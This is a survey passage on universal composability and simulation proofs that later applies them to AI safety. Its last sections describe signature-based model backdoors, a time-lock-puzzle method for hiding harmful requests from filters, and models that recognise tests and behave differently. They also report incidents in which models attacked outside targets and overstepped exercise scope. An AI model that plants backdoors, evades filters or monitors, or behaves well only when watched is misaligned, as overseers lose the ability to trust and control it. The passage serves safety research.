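Constructive cryptography starts at the other end. A resource is anything with an interface for each party and one for the attacker, and a protocol is a set of programs that the honest parties attach to their interfaces. The one-time pad, for example, turns a shared key and an authenticated channel into a secure channel. In general, a protocol π constructs a resource S from a resource R if there is a simulator σ such that

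πR ≈ σS,

where σ attaches to the attacker's interface. If another protocol π′ constructs T from S with simulator σ′, then

π′πR ≈ π′σS = σπ′S ≈ σσ′T.

The first and last steps use the security of the two protocols. The middle step holds because π′ and σ attach to different interfaces, so their order doesn't matter. The two protocols together therefore construct T from R. The only property of ≈ that this argument needs is that attaching the same programs to two indistinguishable systems leaves them indistinguishable.

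Constructive cryptography does not require Turing machines, so its resources can be quantum systems. *Authentication in Quantum Networks* (Battarbee, Goswami et al., 2026) reports that UC is much more common in the literature, but that quantum information theorists generally prefer constructive cryptography. Constructive cryptography can also express guarantees that hold only between two events. For example, if secrecy has to last only until a key leaks, the simulator does not have to explain old ciphertexts after the leak.

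Hofheinz and Shoup noted in 2012 that abstract cryptography, the general theory behind constructive cryptography, had not yet been fully specified in terms of concrete machines. Anyone who wants to prove a computational result has to supply that specification and define "efficient", even though constructive cryptography keeps this definition separate from the composition theorem.

A related approach comes from programming languages. A compiler is *robust* if compiled programs are as secure as their source programs, whatever code they interact with. Patrignani, Künnemann and Wahby (2019), in *Universal Composability is Robust Compilation*, argue that UC security is closely connected to this property. In their comparison, the ideal functionality corresponds to the source program and the protocol to the compiled program. UC frameworks usually describe the functionality and the protocol in the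 same language, but the 2024 work uses robust compilation to transfer UC results from one language to another.

### Counterexamples to the composition theorem

The details of naming matter most in the composition theorem. Hofheinz and Shoup found that the theorem was, strictly speaking, false in the 2005 version of UC. Their counterexample uses two one-party protocols, here called Copy and Flip. In both, the party asks the adversary for a bit. It outputs that bit in Copy and the opposite bit in Flip.

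Flip UC-emulates Copy, because the simulator can invert each bit before passing it on. Now consider a larger protocol, ρ, that receives a bit c from the environment E. If c = 0, it starts Copy as a subroutine, and if c = 1, it starts Flip. The subroutine has the same machine identifier in both cases, and ρ outputs whatever bit it returns. Replacing Copy with Flip gives a protocol ρ₁ that always runs Flip. By the composition theorem, ρ₁ should UC-emulate ρ, but E can tell them apart:

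1. E picks c at random and gives it to the party.
2. When the subroutine asks for a bit, E tells the adversary to answer 0.
3. E outputs 1 if the party outputs 1.

With ρ₁, the party always outputs 1, because Flip inverts the 0. With ρ, the simulator must choose an answer s. The party then outputs s if c = 0 and 1 − s if c = 1. The simulator has no access to c, and the 2005 version does not reveal to it which program the subroutine is running. Whatever s it chooses, the party outputs 1 with probability 1/2, so E has an advantage of 1/2.

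The usual proof of the theorem builds a simulator that treats each replaced session separately. In this case, the simulator would have to invert the bit for Copy and leave it unchanged for Flip, but it cannot distinguish the two. Hofheinz and Shoup concluded that any repair must let the adversary determine which program a machine runs and which larger protocol it belongs to. In GNUC, the machine's name provides this information. The current version of UC requires each session to reveal to the adversary, on request, whether a given machine is part of it.

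Rausch and colleagues later found another error in the version of UC published in the *Journal of the ACM*. Its rules let the adversary reveal its identity, including its program, to the machines it contacts. A protocol can then behave differently towards a simulator than towards the attacker the simulator imitates, so the composition theorem fails. Earlier versions had removed this information, so they treat the change as an oversight and restore the old rule.

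Chevalier and Sageloli (2025) criticize UC more severely in *Diving Deep Into UC*, which appeared in *IACR Communications in Cryptology* in 2026. They conclude that nearly all of UC's fundamental concepts have flaws. They present counterexamples, weaknesses in the proof of the composition theorem, and limitations that make the framework unusable for important classes of protocols. Their revised definitions stay as close as possible to the original, but they say the changes are not trivial. Chevalier had also worked on the comparison with the IITM model, which proposed much smaller repairs.

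Canetti has dealt with some earlier criticism. Wikström mentions that the online version of the UC paper discusses known problems, and a recent tutorial by Canetti adds conditions that the formal definition lacked. Canetti last revised the UC paper in 2020, before Chevalier and Sageloli's findings.

There is little sign that these errors have made any deployed protocol insecure. Hofheinz and Shoup say that none of their objections reveals a gap in the security proof of an existing protocol. Wikström finds no flaws in the basic parts of UC that practical protocols need, and Rausch and colleagues expect their repairs to be compatible with published results. Chevalier and Sageloli name no broken protocol in the summary of their findings. This evidence is only partly reassuring, because a security proof that relies on a false theorem is invalid even if nobody can attack the protocol.

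### Proofs by diagram

*UC, Categorically* (Farshim, Karvonen and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) rebuilds part of UC using category theory, the mathematics of composition. It draws protocols as boxes connected by wires, with separate wires for the honest parties and the adversary. These *string diagrams* look like the informal sketches cryptographers often make, but they follow exact rules, so a sequence of them can be a complete proof.

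To prove the composition theorem, suppose that a resource r UC-emulates a resource s. There is then a simulator b, attached to the adversary's wires, such that r ≈ bs. Let f be a larger protocol that uses r through the honest parties' wires. Attaching f to both sides gives

fr ≈ fbs = bfs.

The boxes f and b act on different wires, so they can be applied in either order, as in constructive cryptography. Therefore f with r emulates f with s, and b is still the simulator. Farshim and colleagues also prove that secure constructions remain secure when combined in sequence or in parallel, that simulating the dummy adversary is enough, and that the theorem covers resources shared by several protocols, such as a global clock.

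These proofs again require that ≈ still holds after attaching further boxes or placing systems side by side. Farshim and colleagues check this once for networks of interactive Turing machines, by treating everything that surrounds the system as part of the environment. To reuse the theorems for another model of computation, such as quantum machines or programs in a special-purpose language, one would have to check only this condition.

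The theory avoids the dispute over names because it covers only systems with a fixed number of parties and sessions. The wires determine which machines can communicate, so the machines don't need names. The Copy and Flip counterexample doesn't apply either, because both subroutines exist from the start and each has its own wire to the adversary, which lets the simulator identify which one is requesting a bit.

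The general theory also leaves efficiency and scheduling unspecified. To compare it with UC, Farshim and colleagues adopt UC's rule that one machine runs at a time, and they assume a definition of efficiency under which a single efficient machine can replace any network of efficient machines. Their composition theorem holds without this assumption because the environment can itself be a network. Prabhakaran and Sahai's counterexample showed that Canetti's theorem needs it, because an efficient environment could not run a second copy of their unbounded functionality F. If the model admits F as a machine, the environment in Farshim and colleagues' theorem can contain that second copy. It can then distinguish F from the protocol that was supposed to realise it, so the protocol does not meet the theorem's condition.

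This is a simplification, but it settles the disputes only for fixed systems. The errors that Hofheinz and Shoup found arose largely from machines created during the run, and a theory without such machines gives no basis for choosing among the competing rules for them.

### Moving proofs between frameworks

If two frameworks are incompatible, a protocol proved secure in one cannot automatically replace a functionality in the other, which defeats much of the purpose of composition. Rausch and colleagues say they were the first to relate two complete models by translating one into the other. They list 14 differences between UC and the IITM model, seven of which concern how machines address and authenticate messages. They then show how to translate every UC protocol into an IITM protocol with the same behaviour. If one protocol UC-emulates another, its translation also emulates the other's translation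 in the IITM model.

Results in the IITM model cannot in general be translated to UC, because the IITM model permits protocols and simulators that exceed UC's time limits. A result can carry over only if both its protocols and its simulator obey those limits, and Rausch and colleagues left a full translation of even these results to future work.

Translation is easier for the simplified frameworks. Canetti, Cohen and Lindell show how to transform a protocol that is secure in SUC into one that is secure in full UC. Wikström gives reversible transformations that reduce any protocol in his framework to one that uses at most one ideal functionality, so a comparison with another framework has to cover only that case. For fixed systems, Farshim and colleagues translate in both directions between their diagrams and UC, and recover Canetti's composition theorem after correcting minor oversights in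 its conditions.

Some extensions need no translation between frameworks because they do not depend on the details of any one. For example, Graf and colleagues add accountability to ideal functionalities. The adversary may break a property, such as the correctness of an election result, only if it supplies a verdict that blames at least one party that misbehaved. They define this in iUC but say that it works equally well in UC, GNUC and constructive cryptography.

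The translation into the IITM model also offers some protection against errors in UC's composition theorem. Rausch and colleagues show that, once the individual protocols have been translated, the combined system can be proved secure with the IITM model's theorem instead of UC's. However, the translation cannot repair a flaw in the definition of security for a single session, and Chevalier and Sageloli criticize nearly all of UC's basic concepts.

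## Machine-checked simulation proofs

The composition theorem in the 2005 version of UC was false, and Hofheinz and Shoup published a counterexample about six years later. Proof assistants are programs designed to catch such mistakes by accepting a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) surveys their use in cryptography. It explains that cryptographers had begun writing security experiments as programs and dividing proofs into small steps, which makes the steps suitable for a computer to check.

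### What the computer checks

For a UC proof, the user writes the protocol, the ideal functionality and the simulator as programs. The adversary and the environment E are left unspecified because the proof must hold whatever programs take their place. The user then supplies a chain of intermediate programs leading from the real world to the ideal world. For each neighbouring pair, the proof assistant checks a proof that E's probability of outputting 1 is the same in both or differs by at most a stated error. The sum of these errors bounds E's advantage.

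The one-time pad is a short example of a step with error 0. Let g generate a group of prime order, and let t be Alice's message, encoded as a group element. The adversary sees the output of the first program below in the real world and the output of the second in the ideal world. The simulator can run the second program because that program doesn't use t.

1. Pick a random exponent q and send t · g^q.
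2. Pick a random exponent r and send g^r.

To prove the programs equivalent, the user pairs each q with the r for which g^r = t · g^q. In a group with 11 elements and t = g³, for example, r is the remainder when q + 3 is divided by 11. This pairing uses every exponent exactly once, each exponent has probability 1/11 in both programs, and paired runs send the same element, so the two outputs have the same distribution. The proof assistant checks that the pairing is one-to-one and that the paired outputs agree. The system of rules for reasoning about two programs together in this way is called *probabilistic relational Hoare logic*.

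### A key exchange in EasyCrypt

EasyCrypt is a proof assistant for cryptography. Users write programs in a simple language and prove facts about them step by step, while automatic solvers handle routine goals. *EasyUC* (Canetti, Stoughton and Varia, 2019) uses it to check a modular UC proof from beginning to end, including the composition of its parts. The example is a protocol that sends one secret message.

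Alice and Bob first agree on a key by Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Alice picks a random exponent a and sends g^a, Bob picks a random exponent b and sends g^b, and both can then compute g^(ab). Alice uses this key as a one-time pad for her message.

The ideal key exchange picks a random q and gives g^q to both parties. The simulator doesn't know q, so it picks its own a and b and shows the adversary g^a and g^b. The key in the ideal world therefore has nothing to do with the messages that the adversary sees. The proof has to show that E cannot detect this, and its chain has roughly these steps:

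| Change to the program | Error |
|---|---|
| Merge the real protocol and its message-forwarding subroutines into one program | 0 |
| Pick a and b at the start instead of when the parties need them | 0 |
| Replace the key g^(ab) with g^q for a random q | Advantage of an algorithm B against DDH |
| Pick the exponents when needed again, and divide the program into the ideal functionality and the simulator | 0 |

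The third step relies on the DDH assumption that g^(ab) looks random even alongside g^a and g^b. Just before this step, the program uses a and b only to compute g^a, g^b and g^(ab), so we can build an algorithm B that receives three group elements and uses them in place of these values. B runs the whole program, including E and the adversary, and outputs E's answer. If the third element is g^(ab), B runs the program from before the step. If it is random, B runs the program from after the step. The step therefore changes the probability that E outputs 1 by exactly B's advantage.

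The first and last steps compare programs with different structures, so pairing their random choices is not enough. Canetti and colleagues define a relation between the memories of the two programs and show that every message preserves it. E and the adversary can be any programs that do not read or change the variables of the protocol or the simulator. Each theorem has to list these forbidden variables, because E could otherwise read them to find out which world it was in.

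The messaging protocol has its own proof, which assumes an ideal key exchange. Replacing the ideal key exchange with the real one requires an instance of the composition theorem. As in the usual proof of that theorem, Canetti and colleagues move the rest of the system, here the messaging protocol, into the environment. They proved that this move changes nothing separately for the real and the ideal key exchange, in two proofs that are identical apart from the names. They would have preferred a single proof for an arbitrary key exchange, but an arbitrary key exchange could pass messages back and forth with the adversary forever, which EasyCrypt's logic could not handle.

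The final theorem bounds E's advantage against the complete protocol by B's advantage against DDH, where B now also runs the messaging protocol. The development took nine months and some 18,000 lines of definitions and proofs, for a protocol in which Alice and Bob exchange three messages. Canetti and colleagues report no error in the standard pen-and-paper argument, and they admit that this much effort would not scale.

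### What EasyUC leaves out

The most serious omission is running time, which EasyCrypt could not measure in 2019. An algorithm with unlimited time can recover a from g^a and break DDH almost every time, so the bound in the theorem is useful only if B is efficient. The user has to show this on paper. Barthe reports that EasyCrypt now has a module system that accounts for resources, and that researchers have applied it to universal composability.

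The adversary in the example can read and delay messages, but it cannot alter them or corrupt Alice or Bob. The number of machines is fixed before the run. A user can prepare as many copies of a functionality as the system needs, but the protocol cannot create new ones as it runs. EasyUC therefore avoids the disputes about how machines get their names. Farshim and colleagues, whose diagrams also avoid these disputes, describe EasyUC's setting as essentially the same as theirs.

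EasyCrypt also cannot prove the composition theorem for all larger protocols, because it cannot reason by induction over all programs. Canetti and colleagues suggest proving the theorem in a separate formal model of EasyCrypt and then adding it as a built-in rule. They also suggest automating the proof of each instance, which would not require users to trust a new rule. Farshim and colleagues say that their diagrams translate into equations and are suitable for computer formalisation. A machine-checked version of their proof would supply the missing theorem for fixed systems.

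Much of the 18,000 lines is routine code. EasyCrypt programs call each other as procedures, whereas UC machines pass control by sending messages, so every functionality needs a loop that routes messages between its parts. In 2019, Canetti and colleagues were designing a specification language that would generate this code and check rules that EasyUC users have to check by hand, such as the rule that a simulator must not interfere with messages between E and the adversary. They wanted cryptographers without training in formal methods to be able to use it. The language would make specifications easier to write, but the proofs would also need better automation, because EasyCrypt users had to guide the proof assistant through the possible paths of both programs, often one case at a time.

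### Proofs in Isabelle and Rocq

EasyCrypt is a standalone tool, but most of the alternatives are libraries for general-purpose proof assistants. CryptHOL, a library for Isabelle, represents an interactive system by its reply to the next message and the system it then becomes. Systems represented this way are easy to connect, which suits constructive cryptography.

At about the same time as EasyUC, Lochbihler and Sefidgar used CryptHOL to formalise parts of constructive cryptography. Their example securely combines a one-time pad with message authentication, whereas EasyUC assumes authentication. The pad needs authentication because an attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext also flips the same bit of the message.

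Composability frameworks differ on who delivers messages, and a later extension addresses this. It divides a resource into a core that behaves the same in every communication model and a remainder that may interact with the core only in restricted ways. Composition theorems guarantee security for any remainder that satisfies the restrictions, so changing the network does not require a new proof of the core. The running example builds a secure channel from Diffie–Hellman key exchange, much as EasyUC does.

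Researchers have also used CryptHOL to verify much of the textbook material on simulation. Barthe reports that Butler and co-authors used it to verify commitments, oblivious transfer, secure two-party computation and Σ-protocols, which are three-message proofs like the one for graph isomorphism.

SSProve is a library for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. It supports *state-separating proofs*, which divide a security experiment into packages. Each package has private variables and procedures that other packages can call. If R ∘ G stands for a package R that calls a package G, then

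A ∘ (R ∘ G) = (A ∘ R) ∘ G.

On the left, an adversary A attacks a large system. On the right, A and R together form an adversary against G alone. So if R is efficient and no efficient adversary can distinguish G₀ from G₁, then no efficient A can distinguish R ∘ G₀ from R ∘ G₁. This is the same regrouping that took up so much of the EasyUC proof, but here it follows from a general law. However, the examples Barthe gives for SSProve are a weaker test than a UC proof, because they are standard encryption schemes such as ElGamal, whose usual security games have no simulator.

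Another Rocq library, IPDL (Interactive Probabilistic Dependency Logic), comes closer to simulation proofs. Users describe a protocol by what happens on each communication channel and prove protocols equivalent by rewriting them with equations. Its examples include oblivious transfer and secure two-party computation.

### Treating a protocol as compiled code

All these proofs use tools or libraries made for cryptography. Robust compilation, which keeps compiled programs as secure as their source programs whatever code an attacker links them with, offers another route. Patrignani, Wahby and Künnemann (2019), in *Universal Composability is Secure Compilation*, matched the two fields part by part:

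| Universal composability | Secure compilation |
|---|---|
| Ideal functionality | Source program |
| Protocol | Compiled program |
| Adversary | Code linked with the compiled program |
| Simulator | Code linked with the source program |
| Environment and its output | Trace of observable events |

The matching criterion for a compiler has the same order of quantifiers as UC emulation. For every source program P and every attacker A that one can link with the compiled version of P, there must be an attacker A′ at the source level such that, for every trace t,

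compiled P with A can produce t exactly when P with A′ can produce t.

Each trace includes its probability, so the two programs must behave identically. Patrignani and colleagues proved in Isabelle that, under some simple conditions, this criterion is equivalent to perfect UC emulation, in which E has advantage 0. This refuted an earlier conjecture that UC corresponds to *full abstraction*, which requires compiled programs to be equivalent exactly when their source programs are. Barthe mentions a fully abstract compiler that fails to preserve confidentiality, so full abstraction can be a poor guide to security.

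The equivalence allows tools not built for UC to produce UC proofs. Patrignani and colleagues wrote a commitment functionality and a commitment protocol as programs and used DeepSec, an automatic protocol verifier, to check that the two programs' traces are equivalent. They did this for both static corruption and corruption during the run, and they believe the result for corruption during the run was new.

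DeepSec's guarantee holds only in a symbolic model, where the attacker can manipulate messages only by fixed algebraic rules, such as decrypting a ciphertext with the right key. The model excludes attacks that exploit the mathematics inside the encryption scheme.

Perfect emulation is also too strict for most real protocols. In a commitment scheme by Canetti and Fischlin, everyone knows a random string σ. Alice commits to 0 by publishing the output p of a pseudorandom generator and to 1 by publishing p ⊕ σ. An attacker with unlimited time can check whether the published string is a possible output of the generator, which almost always reveals the bit. The scheme can therefore be secure only against efficient attackers.

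*Computationally Bounded Robust Compilation and Universally Composable Security* adapts the criterion to such schemes. It replaces identical behaviour with computational indistinguishability and considers only programs, attackers and environments that run in polynomial time. Isabelle checked the proof that the new criterion is equivalent to computational UC security. The proof also works for other notions of equivalence, with perfect emulation as a special case. As an application, the paper uses CryptoVerif, a tool for proving computational indistinguishability, to show that parts of the WireGuard virtual private network protocol are UC-secure.

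In this approach, someone still has to construct the simulator, which here is the source-level attacker A′. Compiler researchers have a technique for this, *backtranslation*, which converts an attack on compiled code into an attack on its source. Patrignani and colleagues hoped in 2019 that compilers would one day generate protocols from specifications as they now generate machine code, but the "compiler" in their commitment proof only translates one given functionality into one given protocol.

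### What a checked proof leaves open

A checked proof can still be wrong if the checking software is flawed. *Machine-checked ZKP for NP-relations* (2021), which uses EasyCrypt to verify zero-knowledge proofs, lists EasyCrypt and its automatic solvers among the components that a user must trust. Users must also trust the tool that extracts executable code from the proof. EasyCrypt's rules for reasoning about programs are built in, and Barthe notes that it contains no formal definition of what its programs mean. Its predecessor CertiCrypt, a Rocq library, included one.

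The program in the proof may also differ from the one people run. A proof assistant could have accepted the published proofs for Trident without revealing the flaw in the version that delays its checks. Some projects narrow this gap by connecting proofs to code. Barthe describes a link between SSProve and Jasmin, a language for fast cryptographic code whose compiler has been verified in Rocq.

No proof assistant can determine whether the ideal functionality specifies what its users want. EasyUC contains two functionalities that pass one message from Alice to Bob. The one for secure messages reveals the sender and recipient to the adversary, and the one for authenticated channels also reveals the message. The two programs are otherwise almost the same. If Canetti and colleagues had used the authenticated-channel functionality as their specification of secure messaging, EasyCrypt would have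 accepted a security proof for a protocol that sends Alice's message unencrypted.

A proof assistant can check further properties of a functionality, as Arapinis and colleagues did with Squirrel, but people have to think of those properties first. Barthe's survey also includes a checked security proof for a searchable encryption scheme, written in another Rocq library. Such a proof remains correct even if the server can work out Alice's search words from the leakage the functionality permits.

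## Which role an AI model plays in a simulation definition

Every proof described so far is about programs that someone wrote down. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, instead gets its behaviour from billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can reliably predict from these numbers what the model will do. Users rely on the model as they would on an honest party, but nobody can guarantee that it will behave as one.

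To apply a real-versus-ideal definition to an AI model, one first has to decide whether the model plays the role of the protocol, a corrupted party or the simulator.

### The model as the protocol

In the most direct translation, the model M is the protocol and the ideal functionality is an ideal assistant F, a hypothetical specification of how M should behave. The environment E consists of the users and everything else M deals with, such as files and websites. M is aligned if it UC-realises F, meaning that a single efficient simulator S makes F look like M to every efficient E.

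Attackers may influence M, for example through text on a website, and S has to reproduce any such influence using only the influence that F permits. Deciding what F should contain is hard, but suppose someone has written it down.

A cryptographer would now turn the real world into the ideal world through a chain of small changes and justify each one. Nobody knows how to do this for a model with billions of trained parameters. The alternative is to test M, but each test covers only one environment.

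Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used an environment close to real use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. The rates of misbehaviour in these replies were usually within a factor of five of the rates after release, but some errors were larger. In "calculator hacking", for example, a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for one model was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

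Williams and colleagues also warn that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The probability that it appears at all is

1 − (1 − 10^(−7))^(10^6) ≈ 9.5%.

A service with 100 million conversations would have ten such failures on average. An attacker who searches for the failure could cause many more, and the definition also covers this attacker because it quantifies over every efficient E.

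More tests do not help against a failure that someone has hidden well enough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoored models, which behave normally except on a sparse set of inputs. A simple way to build one uses digital signatures. A dishonest trainer takes a clean model M and creates a secret signing key and a public key for checking signatures. The backdoored model M′ checks whether part of its input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, M′ does whatever the trainer wants, and otherwise it runs M. Anyone who finds an input on which M and M′ behave differently has found a valid signature without the signing key. So if the signatures are unforgeable, an efficient observer who can only query the model has negligible advantage in telling M′ from M, however many tests it runs.

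M′ is as good as M in every efficient environment that lacks the signing key, so the definition can rule out the backdoor only if it treats the trainer as a party that can be corrupted. E can then obtain the key, sign an input and observe the change in behaviour. If the experiment begins only after training, M′ satisfies the definition whenever M does.

Someone who inspects M′ might notice the signature check. The 2022 paper therefore also examines whether a backdoored model can look like the output of a natural training algorithm. Researchers are still working out how widely such results apply. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends cryptographic undetectability to modern neural networks, while *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through training data lack this kind of protection.

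A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. The 2022 paper gives a way to "immunize" a model while it is in use, and Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and colleagues published a paper in 2025 on removing backdoors without detecting them. In the signature example, the defender would only need to alter each input so that the change invalidates any signature but does not affect a clean model's answer.

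### The model as a corrupted party

One can also stop trying to vouch for the model and treat it as a malicious corrupted party, which may run any efficient program. The honest part of the protocol is then everything around the model, such as access controls, monitoring software and human reviewers. The ideal functionality specifies the most that the model can achieve. For a model that edits software, it might do the following:

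1. Give the model the task and a copy of the code.
2. Accept one proposed change.
3. Show the change to a human reviewer and apply it only if the reviewer approves.

The system around the model is secure if a simulator that can only propose a change can reproduce the effect of anything the model does. This definition requires no assumptions about the model's training, and the honest programs are ordinary software that people can analyse. But the guarantee is limited, because the ideal functionality also allows the model to propose changes that are useless or that contain sabotage the reviewer overlooks.

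Such limits would have mattered in July 2026, when some models that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing on cybersecurity exercises acted against real people and organisations outside the exercises. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the worst case, in which Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted malicious code to an uninvolved person's software project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. An ideal functionality confined to the exercise's own computers would not permit this attack, so no simulator could reproduce it. A system that realised this functionality would therefore have stopped the attack, whatever caused it.

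Instructions to the model do not provide this kind of protection. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested an OpenAI model in simulated exercises with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing, the model acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. Adding the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" reduced this to 4 of 49. That is a large improvement, but a malicious party could ignore the line every time. In 44% of runs in the same ten scenarios, the model treated as permission an automated message telling it to proceed.

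### Filters that are weaker than the model

If a model answers questions from the public, access controls are not enough, and the surrounding system also has to check the text itself. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider an untrusted model placed between a prompt filter and an answer filter, and prove that for some models such filters cannot work. The published version is *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

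Let G be a program that generates harmless prompts, with enough variety that there are many possible ones. The main theorem states that there are a model M′ and an attacker's program G′, about as fast as G, such that

- prompts from G′ make M′ produce harmful output, and
- no filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can distinguish prompts from G′ from prompts from G.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers. In the classic construction, n is the product of two secret primes p and q, and the solution is r^(2^t) mod n for a public number r. Without p and q, the only known way to find the solution is to start with r and square t times in sequence. The creator knows p and q, and can first reduce the exponent 2^t modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, with p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, a solver needs ten squarings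 modulo 77 to get 16. The creator divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16.

The attack then works as follows:

1. G′ creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request using the solution as the key. It turns the puzzle and the ciphertext into a string R that looks random to anyone without enough time to solve the puzzle.
2. G′ writes a prompt just as G would, but uses R for the random choices. If G tossed a coin to choose between two possible words, for instance, G′ would use the next bit of R.
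3. M′ works out R from the words of the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

Ball and colleagues show how to recover R even when the possible words are not equally likely. A fast filter that could distinguish the two kinds of prompts could also distinguish R from a random string, which contradicts the assumption. Indistinguishability here protects the attacker's request from the filter, just as it protects the prover's secret from a cheating verifier in a zero-knowledge proof.

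The theorem shows only that such a model exists, and M′ is contrived. A particular real model may be easier to filter. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body that cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works for every model. The theorem also leaves open whether a filter with as much computing power as the model could work. The 2025 version rules this out for models that cooperate with the attacker. For example, if the model and the attacker share a secret key, no polynomial-time filter can detect the harmful prompts, provided one-way functions exist.

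A filter could also rewrite prompts, which might destroy the hidden string. Ball and colleagues prove that this fails too if the filter can only make edits that some watermark for generated text can survive.

The result on filtering answers covers filters that run longer than the model, but it depends on a specially constructed measure of harm that takes even longer to compute. This measure represents cases where nobody can judge an answer before seeing its consequences. Filtering answers is easy if harm is easy to recognise.

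In an experiment with 1,097 prompts designed to get around safety measures, the filter Llama Guard missed 34% and ShieldGemma missed 79%. When the researchers disguised the prompts by shifting each letter along the alphabet, Llama Guard missed 88% and ShieldGemma missed 92%. This shows that a little extra work can defeat small filters, although a letter shift is much easier to undo than a time-lock puzzle. These results don't apply to blocking a network connection, which stops all messages, harmful or not.

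### The model as a simulator

A zero-knowledge simulator doesn't know the prover's secret, but it produces a conversation that the verifier accepts. A model could similarly produce what evaluators expect of an ideal assistant and behave differently elsewhere. The formal definition rules this out because it covers every efficient environment, including those in which people use the model. An evaluation covers only the environments tested. If the model can recognise them, evaluators may be unable to distinguish it from the ideal assistant, but that doesn't guarantee it will behave the same way in use. The result may even be a risk, because it gives people a reason to trust a model that behaves badly in use.

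Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it does not classify a conversation as a test. If it recognises a fraction α of tests and mistakes a fraction β of real conversations for tests, it misbehaves in 1 − α of tests and 1 − β of real conversations. Williams and colleagues measured both fractions by showing complete transcripts to separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which classified as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations and 5.38% of those from real use. A model that used this ability to hide misbehaviour would misbehave in at most 1.1% of tests and about 94.6% of real conversations.

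There is no evidence that GPT-5.2 does this, and a model in the middle of a task has less information than a complete transcript provides. The calculation shows only how much an evaluation could miss.

A model can also behave inconsistently without recognising a test. To investigate the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 in a simulation just before the attack, with a summary of its earlier work. They edited the summary to add evidence that the target was a real, uninvolved person. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An evaluation that only asked questions would therefore have missed the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues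 attribute the attacks to reasoning biased towards completing the task, and suggest that training may have generalised differently to questions and to long tasks.

### How well models recognise tests

For *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had 12 models classify 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They measured the probability that a model gives a random evaluation transcript a higher score than a random real one, where 0.5 is chance. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. These figures depend on the choice of transcripts. For example, how much a real conversation looked like a test depended partly on which model wrote the replies. The method also assumes that models answer honestly.

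A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. When AISI asked Anthropic's models after an interaction, the detection rate was 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 45.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate at which they mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* to show that a low rate of such remarks is not reassuring.

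Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether they could detect silent recognition from a model's internal activity. They trained an open model to add the sign § to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, but not to mention evaluations in its reasoning. They tried ten simple detectors, called linear probes, and two other kinds of method on the activity before the sign appeared. None reliably predicted the sign, even though the model relied on conspicuous cues.

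Those cues may be superficial. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that linear probes respond mostly to the standard formats of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts. This is good reason to doubt that the probes detect a general concept of being tested. But evaluations can still mislead, because a model can behave differently when it sees an exam format without having such a concept.

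The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being evaluated. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI found in September 2025 that adding or removing reasoning about being evaluated changed how often models took covert actions. A 2026 study of open models found at most small effects on their answers. The effect can also go in either direction. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if there seem to be no real consequences.

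AISI encountered both problems when it tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. Three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer, but they were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it described the results of its actions as fabricated in its reasoning, so it might behave differently on a real network. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed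 to recognise the evaluation.

### The evaluator as a simulator

Evaluators can respond by making tests look like real use. This reverses the roles, with the evaluator as the simulator and the model as the distinguisher. Let B be any behaviour that one can detect efficiently, and suppose it occurs with probability p_test in tests and p_use in real use. If no efficient algorithm can distinguish tests from real use with advantage above ε, then checking for B cannot do so either, and

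p_use ≤ p_test + ε.

Indistinguishability is now a guarantee again, even for models that try to cheat. The guarantee holds even if a model suspects a test, as long as it is equally suspicious in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) similarly argues that if the same tasks occur in evaluations and in real use, any suspicion they cause should occur in both.

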